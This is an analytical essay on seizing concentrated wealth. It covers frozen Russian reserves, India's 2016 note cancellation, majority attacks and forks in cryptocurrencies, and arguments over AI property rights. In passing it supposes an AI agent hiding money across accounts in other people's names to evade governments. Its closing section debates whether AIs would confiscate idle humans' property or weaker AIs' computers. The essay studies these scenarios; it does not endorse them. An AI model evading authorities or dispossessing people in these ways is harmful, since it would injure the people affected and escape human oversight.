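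The devaluation itself helped the economy. Industrial production rose by 57 per cent between March and July 1933. Hausman, Rhode and Wieland (2019), in *Recovery from the Great Depression*, attribute a substantial part of this rise to higher crop prices, which gave indebted farmers more to spend. Car sales grew fastest in the places that gained most from those prices. But the banking panic also ended that spring. Lenders also had few better alternatives, since Britain had already left the gold standard. A government that broke its promises while its rivals kept theirs might pay much more for new loans.

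### India's cancelled notes, 2016

On 8 November 2016, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. These notes made up about 86 per cent of India's cash by value. The government used section 26(2) of the Reserve Bank of India Act, which lets it cancel notes on the central bank's recommendation. People had until 30 December to deposit their old notes in a bank. The main targets were people hoarding untaxed cash, who would supposedly have to explain their money or lose it.

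The government's chief lawyer told the Supreme Court he expected that 4 to 5 trillion rupees would not come back. According to the Reserve Bank's *Annual Report 2017–18*, 15.31 trillion of the 15.42 trillion rupees were returned, or 99.3 per cent.

Hoarders kept their money mostly by making it look like ordinary savings. The government had promised not to question deposits of up to 250,000 rupees, so someone with 10 million rupees could divide the notes among 40 people, pay them a 20 per cent commission, and keep 8 million. Balances in the basic accounts that banks had opened for poor Indians rose from 456 billion to 746 billion rupees in a month, though much of this was probably the account holders' own savings. Other people bought gold on the night of the announcement or paid their workers months in advance. Many tax evaders also had little cash to lose, because they kept their wealth in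 land, jewellery and businesses. In earlier tax raids, only about a twentieth of the undeclared wealth officials found was in cash.

A bank deposit leaves a record, so some hoarders may have paid later. The tax department questioned about 1.8 million people whose deposits did not seem to match their incomes. But the cancellation itself destroyed only about 0.11 trillion rupees of claims.

The policy cost everyone else far more than that. In *Cash and the Economy*, Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) compared districts that received new notes quickly with districts that had to wait. They estimate that the shortage cut national output by at least 2 per cent in the last quarter of 2016, and that the effect faded over the next few months. India's output was roughly 39 trillion rupees a quarter, so the loss was around 0.8 trillion, about seven times the value of the notes that never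 came back.

Indians' cash holdings rose from about 18 trillion rupees just before the announcement to 31 trillion six years later. The Supreme Court upheld the cancellation in January 2023 by four votes to one.

### Russia's frozen reserves

Within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union and the G7 governments barred their financial institutions from moving the Russian central bank's money. Xinhua's *Most frozen assets returned to Russia* (2026) puts the frozen amount at about €260 billion, roughly half of Russia's reserves at the time. About €210 billion of it is in the EU, mostly at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for investors and passes on the payments. Most of the rest is in other G7 countries, such as Japan and Britain.

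When one of these bonds matures, the issuer repays Euroclear in cash. Euroclear cannot send the cash to Moscow, so it invests the money and earns interest. According to Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026), Russian assets under sanctions, including some that belong to other Russian owners, made up €202 billion of its €241 billion balance sheet and earned €2.3 billion in six months. Euroclear had already passed €6.6 billion of its windfall to the EU, which uses the money to support Ukraine, and expected to pay another €1.4 billion in July.

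The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) prohibits any transfer of Russia's reserves but leaves their ownership unchanged. It treats the cash building up at Euroclear as money that does not belong to Russia's central bank, even though the bank still has a claim on Euroclear. The EU can therefore use the interest without formally taking the reserves.

Until December 2025, the freeze lapsed every six months unless all 27 member states renewed it. The new regulation has no fixed end date. The Council passed it by majority vote, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026). It would keep the reserves blocked even if the ordinary sanctions expired (Mayer Brown, 2025). It ends when Russia stops the war, pays Ukraine enough reparations for reconstruction, and no longer poses a serious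 risk to the EU's economy. The war was still going on in November 2026, and the European Commission had to complete its first yearly review by the end of December.

The regulation also blocks most of Russia's routes to recovering its money through the courts. A Moscow court ruled for the central bank against Euroclear in May 2026 and the company lost its appeal in July, but nobody may enforce such a judgment in the EU. The central bank has also sued in the EU's General Court, arguing that the regulation denies it judicial protection, according to Interfax's *CBR challenges regulation blocking its assets in EU court* (2026). That case was still open in October, when the court let 12 member states join it, as РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026) reports. Hungary challenged the use of the windfall profits and lost in September, when the court found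 it had no jurisdiction over foreign-policy decisions, according to Euronews' *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge to Russian asset aid* (2026).

### Why the EU has not confiscated the money

In late 2025 the EU considered using the reserves themselves to help Ukraine. Belgium resisted because it feared enormous liabilities that other countries would not share, according to The Brussels Times' *EU* (2026), and the member states agreed on an ordinary loan of €90 billion instead. Poland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden tried to revive the idea in August 2026, but Belgium still opposed it, according to Xinhua's *Belgium rejects renewed push on frozen Russian assets* (2026). Shandra's *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed another loan, of €45 billion, in November. On 3 December, Фенин's *Вести счеты* (2026) reported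 that the Dutch foreign ministry had acknowledged that there had been no progress on confiscation.

Belgium's fear is understandable because Euroclear has only about €9.2 billion of core capital. If the EU took €202 billion from it and a court later decided that Euroclear still owed Russia the money, the debt would be 22 times its capital. Its chief executive, Valérie Urbain, has said that no amount of capital would let it withstand a one-sided confiscation, and that international investors had begun to doubt the rule of law in the EU, according to Коммерсантъ's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026).

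Urbain has an interest in giving that warning, and Euroclear's customers have not left in large numbers. In mid-2026 it had a record volume of transactions and held more than €45 trillion of assets for customers, although rising share prices can hide some withdrawals. The sanctions and Russia's countermeasures cost it €146 million directly in six months and €18 million in lost business. Customers might react differently to confiscation.

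### Does using the power weaken it?

Central banks that watched Russia lose access to its euros might hold fewer euros and dollars. If enough of them did, the next freeze would be less effective. The obvious substitute is gold in a country's own vault, which the country can use without relying on a foreign company to carry out its instructions.

Central banks have bought more gold since 2022. The World Gold Council's *Gold Demand Trends* (2026) puts their net purchases at more than 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024 and 863 tonnes in 2025, compared with an annual average of 473 tonnes between 2010 and 2021. At market prices, gold made up 20 per cent of official reserves at the end of 2024, ahead of the euro at 16 per cent, according to the European Central Bank's *The international role of the euro* (2025).

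Several findings suggest that sanctions are part of the reason:

- Arslanalp, Eichengreen and Simpson-Bell (2023), in *Gold as International Reserves*, allowed for the returns on gold and other assets and still found that countries under financial sanctions moved more of their reserves into gold. Sanctions by several major governments together had a larger effect than sanctions by one.
- Ferranti (2022), in *Hedging Sanctions Risk*, found that countries at greater risk of American sanctions increased their gold shares by more between 2016 and 2021.
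- The European Central Bank reports that gold used to become cheaper when inflation-adjusted interest rates rose, because gold pays no interest, but that this relationship broke down in 2022.

The currency figures, which leave out gold, tell a much calmer story. These are approximate shares from the IMF's survey of official reserves:

| Currency | End of 2021 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| US dollar | 59% | 58% |
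| Euro | 21% | 20% |
| Chinese renminbi | 3% | 2% |

The dollar's share had already been falling, from 71 per cent in 1999, and it fell more slowly after the freeze than before it. The euro's share fell by only about a percentage point, although most of the frozen money was in the EU. Goldberg and Hannaoui (2024) found in *Drivers of Dollar Share in Foreign Exchange Reserves* that a small group of countries with large reserves caused the dollar's earlier decline, rather than a general move away from dollars.

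When exchange rates reduce the dollar's share of reserves, it can look as if central banks have decided to hold fewer dollars. Suppose a central bank holds $60 billion and euros worth $40 billion. If the euro rises by 10 per cent, the euros are worth $44 billion and the dollar's share falls from 60 to 57.7 per cent, though the bank has not traded anything. In the second quarter of 2025, the dollar's reported share fell from 57.8 to 56.3 per cent. The IMF's *Dollar's Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter When Adjusted for FX Moves* (2025) attributes 92 per cent of that fall to exchange rates.

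Price matters even more for gold. Central banks bought about 3,200 tonnes from 2022 to 2024, which added at most 9 per cent to their stock, while the price rose by about 45 per cent. Gold's share of reserves rose from 14 per cent to 20 per cent by the end of 2024, but at the 2021 price it would have been about 15 per cent. Their purchases probably helped push up the price, though, so fear of sanctions could explain some of the price rise too.

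Some central banks buy gold for reasons other than fear of a Western freeze. Poland reported buying more than any other central bank in both 2024 and 2025, and it is one of the countries that want the EU to make more use of Russia's reserves. Poles have good reason to want an asset that would survive a war next door. But much of the buying goes unreported, and governments that fear sanctions are probably the least willing to announce their purchases.

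So far, the freeze seems to have encouraged some governments to hold more gold without driving many out of the dollar or the euro. They have few good alternatives, as the renminbi's small share of reserves suggests, and China could freeze reserves too. Total dollar and euro reserves could also stay steady while the countries most likely to face sanctions move out of these currencies. Freezes would then be less effective against the governments they are meant for, even if they still worked against friendly ones.

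### What an effective seizure requires

A government first has to identify the holder. Chase knew whose bars were in its vault, and Euroclear knew which accounts were Russia's, but a bank clerk in Delhi could not tell whether a deposit was a family's savings or a fortieth of someone else's hoard. An AI agent that spread its money over thousands of accounts in other people's names would be similarly hard to identify, and it might manage the accounts more cheaply than a human hoarder could. A government that takes property from everyone, as Soviet Russia did, avoids this problem but does much more harm.

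A freeze also has to come before the holder converts the assets into something the freezing governments can't reach. Russia saw this danger and cut the dollar's share of its reserves from about 46 per cent at the start of 2018 to 11 per cent at the start of 2022. Much of the money went into euros, which gave no protection because Europe and the United States froze the reserves together. Russia kept its 2,300 tonnes of gold at home, where the freeze could not reach it. The gold was worth about $133 billion when the war began and nearly $300 billion when the price passed $4,000 an ounce in October 2025. That paper gain was more than half as large as the frozen reserves.

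Russia had not converted all its holdings because conversion has drawbacks. Gold earns no interest, and an importer who needs to pay a German supplier would rather have euros. A holder that converts too quickly also reveals its intentions, so the best protected holder would convert slowly, years before anyone was thinking about a freeze.

The government must also be able to manage without the holder. The EU could stop payments to Russia with fairly little harm to itself, but it could not take the principal without endangering a company that European markets rely on. Russia could also retaliate against European investors' property inside Russia. A government that depended on one holder for its electricity, weapons or computing power might be unable to impose even a freeze.

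A large holder's main defense is therefore to influence the people who enforce the rules. Suppose the five poorer housemates vote on taking everything above 30 counters from the winner, who has 95 and no vote, and sharing it equally among themselves. Each would gain 13 counters, so any of them might vote against the plan for 14. If the plan needs all five votes, the winner can buy one and keep 81 counters. If it needs only three, the winner has to buy three and keeps 53, which is still much more than the 30 the plan would leave.

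The EU's change of voting rule in 2025 had a similar effect. Under the old rule, a single government could end the sanctions on Russia by refusing to renew them. The new freeze can be lifted early only if the Commission proposes it and at least 15 governments representing 65 per cent of the EU's population agree. Hungary's government, the most likely to have refused, has also been replaced, and the new one expelled ten Russian diplomats in September 2026.

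The order of events also matters, because freezing assets before arguing about confiscation deprives the holder of money it would otherwise use to win the argument. If the housemates lock the 95 counters in a cupboard before they vote, the winner can offer only promises. Freezing does not remove the holder's threats, favours or allies, or the harm that confiscation would do to bystanders. Russia had so much money in one Belgian company that Belgium became the strongest defender of Russia's title to it, even though Belgium was not on Russia's side.

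## Digital currencies whose users can leave a dominant holder behind

The European Union could freeze Russia's reserves because one company in Brussels kept most of the records, but no single company keeps the records of a currency like Bitcoin. Thousands of computers store copies of the same ledger, or blockchain, which lists every payment and so shows who owns what. Computers called miners compete to add each new batch of payments and earn new coins when they succeed. If two versions of the ledger disagree, users accept the one with the most computing work behind it, so anyone with more than half of the computing power can rewrite recent payments. In many newer currencies, control depends instead on how many tokens a person owns and locks up. Users who dislike how someone runs a ledger can fork it, which means copying it and continuing the copy under different rules. People who owned 100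 tokens before the fork usually own 100 on the new ledger too, but the new rules can exclude particular owners.

### Would an attacker ruin their own wealth?

Bitcoin's inventor, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, announced the design on a mailing list in 2008. A reader objected that criminals already controlled networks of 100,000 hijacked computers. Nakamoto replied in *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper* that the honest miners together only needed more computing power than any single attacker had.

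Nakamoto had also considered an attacker with more computing power than all the honest miners combined. Such an attacker could use it to take back payments they had already made, or to earn most of the new coins. Nakamoto thought the attacker "ought to find it more profitable to play by the rules", since cheating would undermine the currency that made up the attacker's own wealth. If so, it would be safe for one holder to have most of the computing power.

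Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, works out how much Bitcoin's security depends on this reasoning. Anyone can become a miner, so competition pushes miners' total spending up to roughly what they earn, which was about $250,000 a block. In his main example, an attack costs about as much as honest miners spend on 20 blocks:

20 × $250,000 = $5 million

Anyone who could steal more than that would have a reason to attack. The attacker would also earn the new coins for the blocks they added. If the price of bitcoins didn't fall and the attacker had no extra costs, these coins would pay for the whole attack.

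An attack is much harder to profit from if it makes the price collapse. Bitcoin miners use chips that are useless for almost anything else, and Budish estimates that these chips were worth about $12.5 billion in total. An outsider would need to buy at least as many to attack. If the attack made bitcoins worthless, the chips would be worthless too, so the attack would have to bring in 2,500 times as much to be worthwhile as if bitcoins kept their value. Budish thinks this may explain why nobody has carried out such an attack on Bitcoin.

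But someone who had bet on a fall in the price would gain from a collapse. Traders can make such bets with futures, and in April 2024 they had about $9 billion of Bitcoin futures open on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and about $24 billion on crypto exchanges. Kroll, Davey and Felten (2013), in *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining*, warned that a motivated adversary might crash the currency. They called this a Goldfinger attack, after the James Bond villain who plans to make America's gold radioactive so that his own will be worth more.

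An attacker can also borrow control. In April 2022, someone briefly borrowed a majority of the voting tokens in Beanstalk Farms, a crypto project, and voted to send the project's funds to their own accounts. The project lost $182 million. Because the tokens were borrowed, the attacker had no reason to care what they would be worth afterwards.

### What attacks did to prices

Smaller currencies have suffered many majority attacks. Baruwa, Bhattacherjee and colleagues, in *User Perceptions of Cryptocurrency Attacks*, list 31. Budish gives figures for several attacks on currencies that began as forks of Bitcoin or Ethereum:

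| Currency | Date | Reported theft | Value of all coins the day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Gold | May 2018 | $18.6 million | $1.0 billion |
| Ethereum Classic | January 2019 | $1.1 million | $560 million |
| Bitcoin Gold | January 2020 | $72,000 | $190 million |
| Ethereum Classic | 1 August 2020 | $5.6 million | $860 million |
| Ethereum Classic | 6 August 2020 | $1.7 million | $840 million |
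| Ethereum Classic | 29 August 2020 | Unknown | $760 million |

Shanaev, Shuraeva and colleagues (2019), in *Cryptocurrency Value and 51% Attacks*, studied 14 attacks on 13 currencies. Prices immediately fell by 12 to 15 per cent and had not recovered a week later.

If the 2018 attack lowered Bitcoin Gold's price by 15 per cent, its owners lost about $150 million, while the thief took $18.6 million. A thief who owned more than about 12 per cent of the coins would have lost money overall. For the theft of 1 August 2020, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 4 per cent. Nakamoto's argument therefore holds fairly well for people who own a large share of a small currency, but an attacker doesn't have to own much of it. CoinDesk reported that NiceHash, which arranges rentals of computing power, acknowledged that its customers may have carried out the 2020 attacks.

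Ethereum Classic survived all of the attacks. After three in a month, its price had fallen 27 per cent over 30 days, compared with 15 per cent for bitcoin. Many owners had received their coins free in a fork and gave them little attention, and an investment trust held about a tenth of the supply. In May 2021, during a crypto boom, all the coins were worth $15.6 billion, about 20 times as much as before the last attack.

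Miners have sometimes left a dominant pool before it could do any harm. Pools combine many miners' computing power and share the earnings, and in 2014 a pool called GHash.io came close to controlling half of Bitcoin's computing power. Several miners withdrew to reduce the danger, according to *Social Media Perceptions of 51% Attacks on Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (2023). GHash.io later promised to stay below 40 per cent. Few dominant holders have limited themselves so openly, but a pool is also unusually easy to leave, because it doesn't own its members' machines and they can switch to another pool in minutes.

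### The contest over Monero, 2025

In August 2025 a network called Qubic announced that it controlled 51 per cent of the mining of Monero, a currency that hides who pays whom. Qubic has its own token, and it sold the Monero it mined to buy back those tokens and pay its miners bonuses. So its supporters had much more to lose from a fall in Qubic's token than from a fall in Monero.

*Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025) found that Qubic produced an average of 23 per cent of Monero's blocks. Its share approached or briefly exceeded half in a few separate hours, but never reached 51 per cent over a whole day. The campaign made Monero's ledger less reliable and cost Qubic money. Ordinary mining would have earned Qubic about 11,505 blocks, 4 per cent more than the 11,045 it earned.

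From 1 August to 17 October, Monero's price fell by only 1 per cent, while Qubic's token lost 43 per cent, probably partly because crypto prices crashed on 10 October. Lee and Kim point out that Qubic may have benefited from the publicity. But if the campaign was meant to make Monero worthless, it failed. Monero's users didn't need to fork the ledger, because Qubic never controlled it for long.

### Steem and Hive, 2020

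Steem is a blogging network with its own currency. Users who lock up their tokens can vote for the 20 "witnesses" who run the ledger. *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020) explains that each vote counts in proportion to the voter's locked tokens plus those of anyone who has made the voter their proxy.

In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of a rival network called Tron, bought the company that had created Steem, along with its large block of tokens. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on projects governed by token votes, puts Sun's share at 30 per cent of the supply, while CoinDesk's *Steem Hard Forks Today Over Fears of Justin Sun Power Grab* (2020) puts it at perhaps 20 per cent. The company had mined these tokens before most people knew about Steem, and users expected it to spend them on development and not to vote with them.

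The witnesses froze the tokens. Sun then persuaded several exchanges, including Binance and Huobi, to vote with their customers' tokens, and the combined votes replaced the witnesses with Sun's candidates. The exchanges had to lock the tokens to vote, and *SteemOps* (2021) notes that owners can withdraw locked tokens only in thirteen weekly instalments.

The users who had lost the vote left and launched Hive on 20 March. The Block's *Steem community plans hard fork to expel Justin Sun's Steemit* (2020) had described it as a direct copy of the existing blockchain with a few small upgrades. Nearly everyone received one HIVE for each STEEM they owned, but Sun received none for his block of tokens. Binance and Huobi had by then changed sides and agreed to distribute HIVE to their customers, so people could sell it as easily as the old token. A leading Hive supporter told ForkLog that Hive had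 36 experienced volunteer developers, while Sun's company had none left.

The planned fork at first made STEEM more valuable. The day before the fork, the price was up 180 per cent, at about $0.35, according to The Block's *Binance, Huobi to support Steem hard fork into Hive* (2020). Buyers probably wanted the free HIVE that would come with each token. Sun would get no HIVE, and he could not have sold many of his locked tokens before demand faded.

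HIVE outperformed STEEM in its first week of trading, CoinDesk reported. Steem's new managers later confiscated $6.3 million of tokens from users who had opposed them, but someone diverted the tokens almost immediately. In November 2021 a HIVE sold for more than $3, several times the price of a STEEM. Both were worth less than 50 cents by the end of 2024.

HIVE's price was higher partly because there were fewer tokens. If the two networks had been equally valuable and Hive had 20 per cent fewer tokens, each HIVE would have been worth 25 per cent more than a STEEM. The gap in 2021 was much larger, which suggests that buyers valued the Hive network more at the time. Sun kept the old ledger, the website and the tokens, so the purchase wasn't a total loss, but controlling Steem was less useful once many of its writers and developers had left.

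A fork becomes more tempting as one holder's share grows. If the fork leaves out a holder with a share *s* of the tokens, everyone else's share is multiplied by 1 / (1 − *s*). The other users would gain as long as the new currency was worth more than 1 − *s* times the old one, even if the old tokens became worthless.

| Share left out | What 1% of the old tokens becomes | Value at which the others break even |
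|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25% | 80% of the old currency's |
| 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 95% | 20% | 5% |

If leaving a dominant holder behind would halve the currency's value, a holder with 20 per cent of the tokens is fairly safe, but one with 95 per cent isn't, because the other users would still gain by leaving. The prospect of such a gain could also tempt users to exclude anyone rich, however they got their tokens, and a currency whose users did that often would attract few savers.

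### Juno's vote, 2022

Juno's users dealt with a large holder by taking its tokens on the original ledger. The network had given owners of another cryptocurrency up to 50,000 free tokens each, but a firm called CCN had received about 3 million through multiple accounts. Blockworks' *Juno Network Stakeholders To Decide Fate of Whale's Millions* describes how Juno's token holders began voting in March 2022 on a plan to remove more than 98 per cent of CCN's tokens.

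CCN said it managed the money for clients. It offered to split the tokens equally with the community and used them to vote for the offer, but the other voters overwhelmingly rejected it. It then offered to pass the tokens on to its clients after an independent auditor checked their identities, but only 3.6 per cent voted for that. On 29 April, 71.2 per cent approved an upgrade that would move the tokens to a wallet under the community's control, according to Blockworks' *Juno's DAO Votes To Confiscate $35M in Tokens From Whale*.

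Some users objected that this violated CCN's property rights, while many others thought that leaving so much voting power with one holder would endanger the network. The dispute may have cost all of them money. The value of CCN's tokens fell by about 70 per cent during it, from about $122 million to $35 million, although a network outage of a few days in April may also have contributed.

Confiscation by vote, unlike a fork, can be blocked by a holder with most of the votes. CCN lost because it had too few. Ethereum, which switched to control by token owners in 2022, has a similar problem. Its software can destroy the locked tokens of anyone who approves two conflicting versions of the ledger, but Budish reports that an attacker with two-thirds or more of the locked tokens could withdraw them before the punishment took effect. The other users would then need a fork or a court.

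Voters may also change their minds. On 19 June 2022, users of the lending service Solend voted to let its developers take over the largest account, because they feared that a forced sale of its assets would cause chaos (Nelson, 2022, *Solana DeFi platform votes to control whale account via 'emergency powers'*). They cancelled the decision the next day (Knight and Nelson, 2022, *Solana DeFi platform votes to reverse 'emergency powers'*). Agreement seems easier to reach when the holder is a thief. In May 2025, the operators of the Sui network froze about $162 million that a hacker had stolen from an exchange, and within a week owners of about 90 per cent of the locked tokens had voted to recover it.

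As with the Hunts' silver, it can be hard to tell how much a holder owns. In July 2024 a group won a vote at Compound, another lending service, with more than 680,000 tokens. Other users had suspected the group of holding about 325,000, according to *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026). Compound's users afterwards gave someone the power to veto proposals like the group's. The veto protects users from another secretive buyer, but they now have to trust whoever holds it.

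### Why leaving was cheap, and what users can't copy

Steem's users could switch unusually easily. Copying the ledger took almost no resources and preserved everyone's posts and savings. Users didn't have to argue over how to share out the new tokens, because everyone but Sun received them according to their old balances. They could also keep their STEEM while they found out whether anyone wanted HIVE, so nobody had to take the risk of moving first.

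The users were also well organised. They already talked to one another every day on the site, and had experienced programmers and a common opponent. But they needed help from a few large exchanges. If Binance and Huobi had stayed on Sun's side, HIVE would have been much harder to sell.

Forks work less well against someone who controls a currency through machines. Hive could leave out Sun's tokens because they were entries in the ledger, but a fork can't remove a miner's computers. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin has pointed out that users can't disable an attacker's mining hardware without disabling everyone else's. Changing the rules so that existing chips no longer worked would therefore ruin honest miners too. If the new currency then relied on ordinary computers, the attacker could rent some and try again.

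Budish also doubts that forks could protect a currency that banks used for very large payments. Somebody has to decide which version of the ledger is fair, so users end up relying on a trusted group, which the design was supposed to make unnecessary. A fork can't undo what happened outside the ledger. If an attacker buys an office building with tokens and a later fork cancels the payment, the attacker keeps the building without having paid for it.

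An owner of land, factories or chips is even harder to leave behind. Suppose one agent owned 95 per cent of a country's farmland, and the land registry was a blockchain. The other citizens could copy the registry in an afternoon and delete the agent's titles, but this wouldn't create any more farmland, and the agent would keep the harvest unless the police enforced the new registry. Similarly, copying a data centre's ownership record doesn't produce more chips. People who didn't want to rely on the owner's chips would have to make their own, and an advanced chip factory takes years to build and can cost more than $20 billion.

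A holder who expects a fork may try to buy such things first, but would need to find buyers for the tokens. Blockworks reported that if CCN had suddenly sold its $122 million of JUNO, it could have used up all the money available to buy the token on decentralised exchanges.

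## The dispute over money and property once AI does most of the work

People who own farmland or factories usually need others to work there, which gives them a reason to leave the workers something. The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of government on this idea in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Roving bandits take everything they find and move on, so people have little reason to produce anything. A "stationary bandit", who settles in one place and drives off rivals, gains more by keeping the peace and taking a regular share as tax.

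Suppose a village grows 100 × (1 − *t*) sacks of grain when the tax rate is *t*. The ruler collects

revenue = 100 × t × (1 − t)

which is highest at a rate of 50 per cent. The villagers then grow 50 sacks and keep 25. At 75 per cent they would grow only 25, and the ruler would get fewer than 19.

Rulers who expect to lose power soon have less reason to limit what they take. Taking all 50 sacks brings in an extra 25 this year, but the villagers will plant nothing for next year. In this example, a ruler gains by taking everything if the chance of staying in power each year is less than even. Similarly, Olson's rule for lasting assets, such as a herd of cattle, is that a ruler gains by confiscating anything worth more than the tax it would yield over the rest of the reign.

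Rulers who earn their own living in the village have more reason to hold back. Dourado, in *An Olsonian puzzle*, notes that Olson expected self-interested majorities to tax less than a stationary bandit would. Suppose a ruling group produces some of the grain, pays the same tax rate as everyone else, and keeps all the revenue. Its best tax rate depends on how much of the grain it grows:

| Ruling group's share of production | Tax rate that suits it best |
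|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 50% or more | 0% |

If the group can tax only the other villagers, its best rate goes back up to 50 per cent.

Suppose the ruler buys machines that can farm the village's land without the villagers. If the machines would grow only 20 sacks a year, taxing the villagers is still better for the ruler. If they would grow 100, the ruler gives up 75 sacks a year by leaving the villagers on their land. Olson's reason for restraint no longer applies once the ruler can produce more without the villagers than they would pay in tax.

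In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), Tyler Cowen objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit much like a profit-maximising firm, which poorly describes Stalin or Mao. An AI that efficiently pursued a single goal might fit the theory better than they did.

### Why AIs might leave human owners alone

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AIs could have a reason to respect people's property even if people produced nothing. Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He wants AIs with stable goals to have the right to earn wages, make contracts, and own things like land and shares.

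Assadi starts by asking why the rest of the United States doesn't seize Alaska's wealth, which is worth about $1 trillion. Seizing it is illegal, but the other 49 states could change the constitution, and they would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason they don't is that a seizure would make everyone else wonder whether they were next. People would work and invest less if they might lose what they earned, so even those whose property was safe would find less to buy.

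AIs that owned property would face the same problem, because if they robbed people, each AI would have to worry that the others might rob it later. A paperclip-making AI might like to own the whole world, but rebelling is risky, and it could instead work for wages and buy paperclips. In Assadi's view, secure property solves a coordination game. It doesn't require the owners to like one another, be equally strong, or even trade. People could therefore live entirely on rents and dividends.

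Assadi names three alternatives that AIs might prefer to the present system:

- A single AI outgrows the rest of civilisation and has no other agents to reassure.
- AIs become so much better than people at working together that they protect only the property of those who can coordinate at their level.
- AIs respect one another's property but not people's, simply because people are not AIs.

The last is like a ruling group that taxes only the other villagers. Assadi doubts that AIs would divide the world this way, because most possible divisions never lead to war and many organisations will include both people and AIs. But he thinks that denying AIs any rights would give them a common cause, as slavery gave one to the people who rebelled in Haiti.

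### Russia, Mexico and Tasmania

Assadi's main evidence that confiscation ruins an economy is Soviet "war communism". Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, banned private trade and requisitioned grain from peasants. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their people.

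The Russian civil war took place in almost the same years, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the damage the confiscations did. Fighting cut factories off from Ukrainian coal, Baku oil and Central Asian cotton, and many would have closed whoever owned them. Industry had also begun to shrink in 1917. It recovered after Lenin allowed private trade again in 1921, but by then most of the fighting was over. The harvest is somewhat better evidence, because peasants who expected officials to take their surplus had a reason to plant less. But there was also a severe drought in 1921.

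The peasants were also working, unlike the people in Assadi's future. A closer parallel is the Russian nobles whose estates peasants seized in 1917 and 1918. Peasants already farmed much of this land and could go on farming it without a landlord. But what happened next fits Assadi's warning, because the state soon requisitioned the peasants' grain and, about twelve years later, took most of their land.

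Assadi also points out that conquerors have rarely taken everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule. He recounts that the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their farms into pasture, until their adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to collect taxes instead. These conquerors behaved like Olson's stationary bandits. Aztec nobles helped the Spanish govern and Chinese farmers paid tax, so we can learn little from these cases about how conquerors treat people they have no use for.

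American settlers could use the Cherokees' land without the Cherokees. President Jefferson wanted the Cherokees to take up modern farming, which would need perhaps a tenth of the land, and give up the rest in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. President Jackson later drove them out. Assadi considers the expulsion irrational because it gave other tribes good reason to distrust American promises and fight. That may be right, but the United States still ended up with nearly all the land, and the Cherokees would have lost most of theirs even under Jefferson's plan.

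Assadi accepts that Tasmania is a counterexample. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its people had much simpler technology than the British who colonised it in the nineteenth century. Settlers killed many Tasmanians, and the colonial government sent most of the survivors to a smaller island, where most of them died. Some Tasmanians have descendants today.

He gives several reasons why the case may not apply to AI. The gap in technology was enormous, the two sides had never shared a system of property, and the Tasmanians had no authorities with whom the British could negotiate. The last reason is doubtful, because the Tasmanians could negotiate. In the early 1830s a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded many of those who remained to leave their land peacefully, so being able to negotiate did not keep them from losing it.

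Filan suggested that the gap between AIs and people would eventually be just as large. Assadi answered that the two groups would have shared a system of property for a long time by then. His answer depends largely on whether a shared legal history can protect people who are both weak and unproductive, and none of his cases tests that.

### Owners who produce nothing

Filan's main objection is that AIs could safely deny property rights to people who do no useful work. Alaskans have jobs and could fight back, and other Americans are in much the same position. An AI that does valuable work has less reason to see its position as similar to an idle human shareholder's. AIs could adopt a rule that only those who produce may own things, which would keep every productive AI safe.

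Assadi replies that productive AIs will not stay productive. Suppose there are three generations of AIs, each more capable than the last. The weakest still has work today, but it will eventually be as obsolete as people are. If it has savings by then, it will want a rule that protects owners who no longer work. The same applies to the other generations as long as better AIs keep arriving.

A rough calculation shows how strong this fear has to be. Suppose people own a share *h* of all wealth, and AIs own the rest. If the AIs divide up people's property in proportion to what they already have, each AI's wealth grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − *h*), as other users' shares do when a fork leaves out a large holder. If the precedent also adds a chance *q* that an AI will later lose everything, its expected wealth becomes

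(1 − q) / (1 − h) × its present wealth

The AIs therefore gain whenever *q* is smaller than *h*. If people own 1 per cent of everything, a 2 per cent chance of being next is enough to deter an AI that cares only about its expected wealth. If people own 90 per cent, the chance has to be above 90 per cent.

Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property through wages and investment. By this calculation, people would be safest after that had happened. The danger would be greatest if AIs stopped needing people while people still owned nearly everything, because people would then be the dominant holder and AIs would be the users who gain by abandoning that holder.

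Some AIs may not expect to become obsolete. Filan imagines that the best possible AIs do 60 per cent of all work and weaker ones do the rest. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs might strike if the stronger ones robbed people, or demand higher wages for the extra risk. Filan points out that the stronger AIs could take the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi responds that the weaker AIs might wreck the computers first. He adds that small, cheap models may always be the best choice for simple jobs, so the stronger AIs would have to rebuild them.

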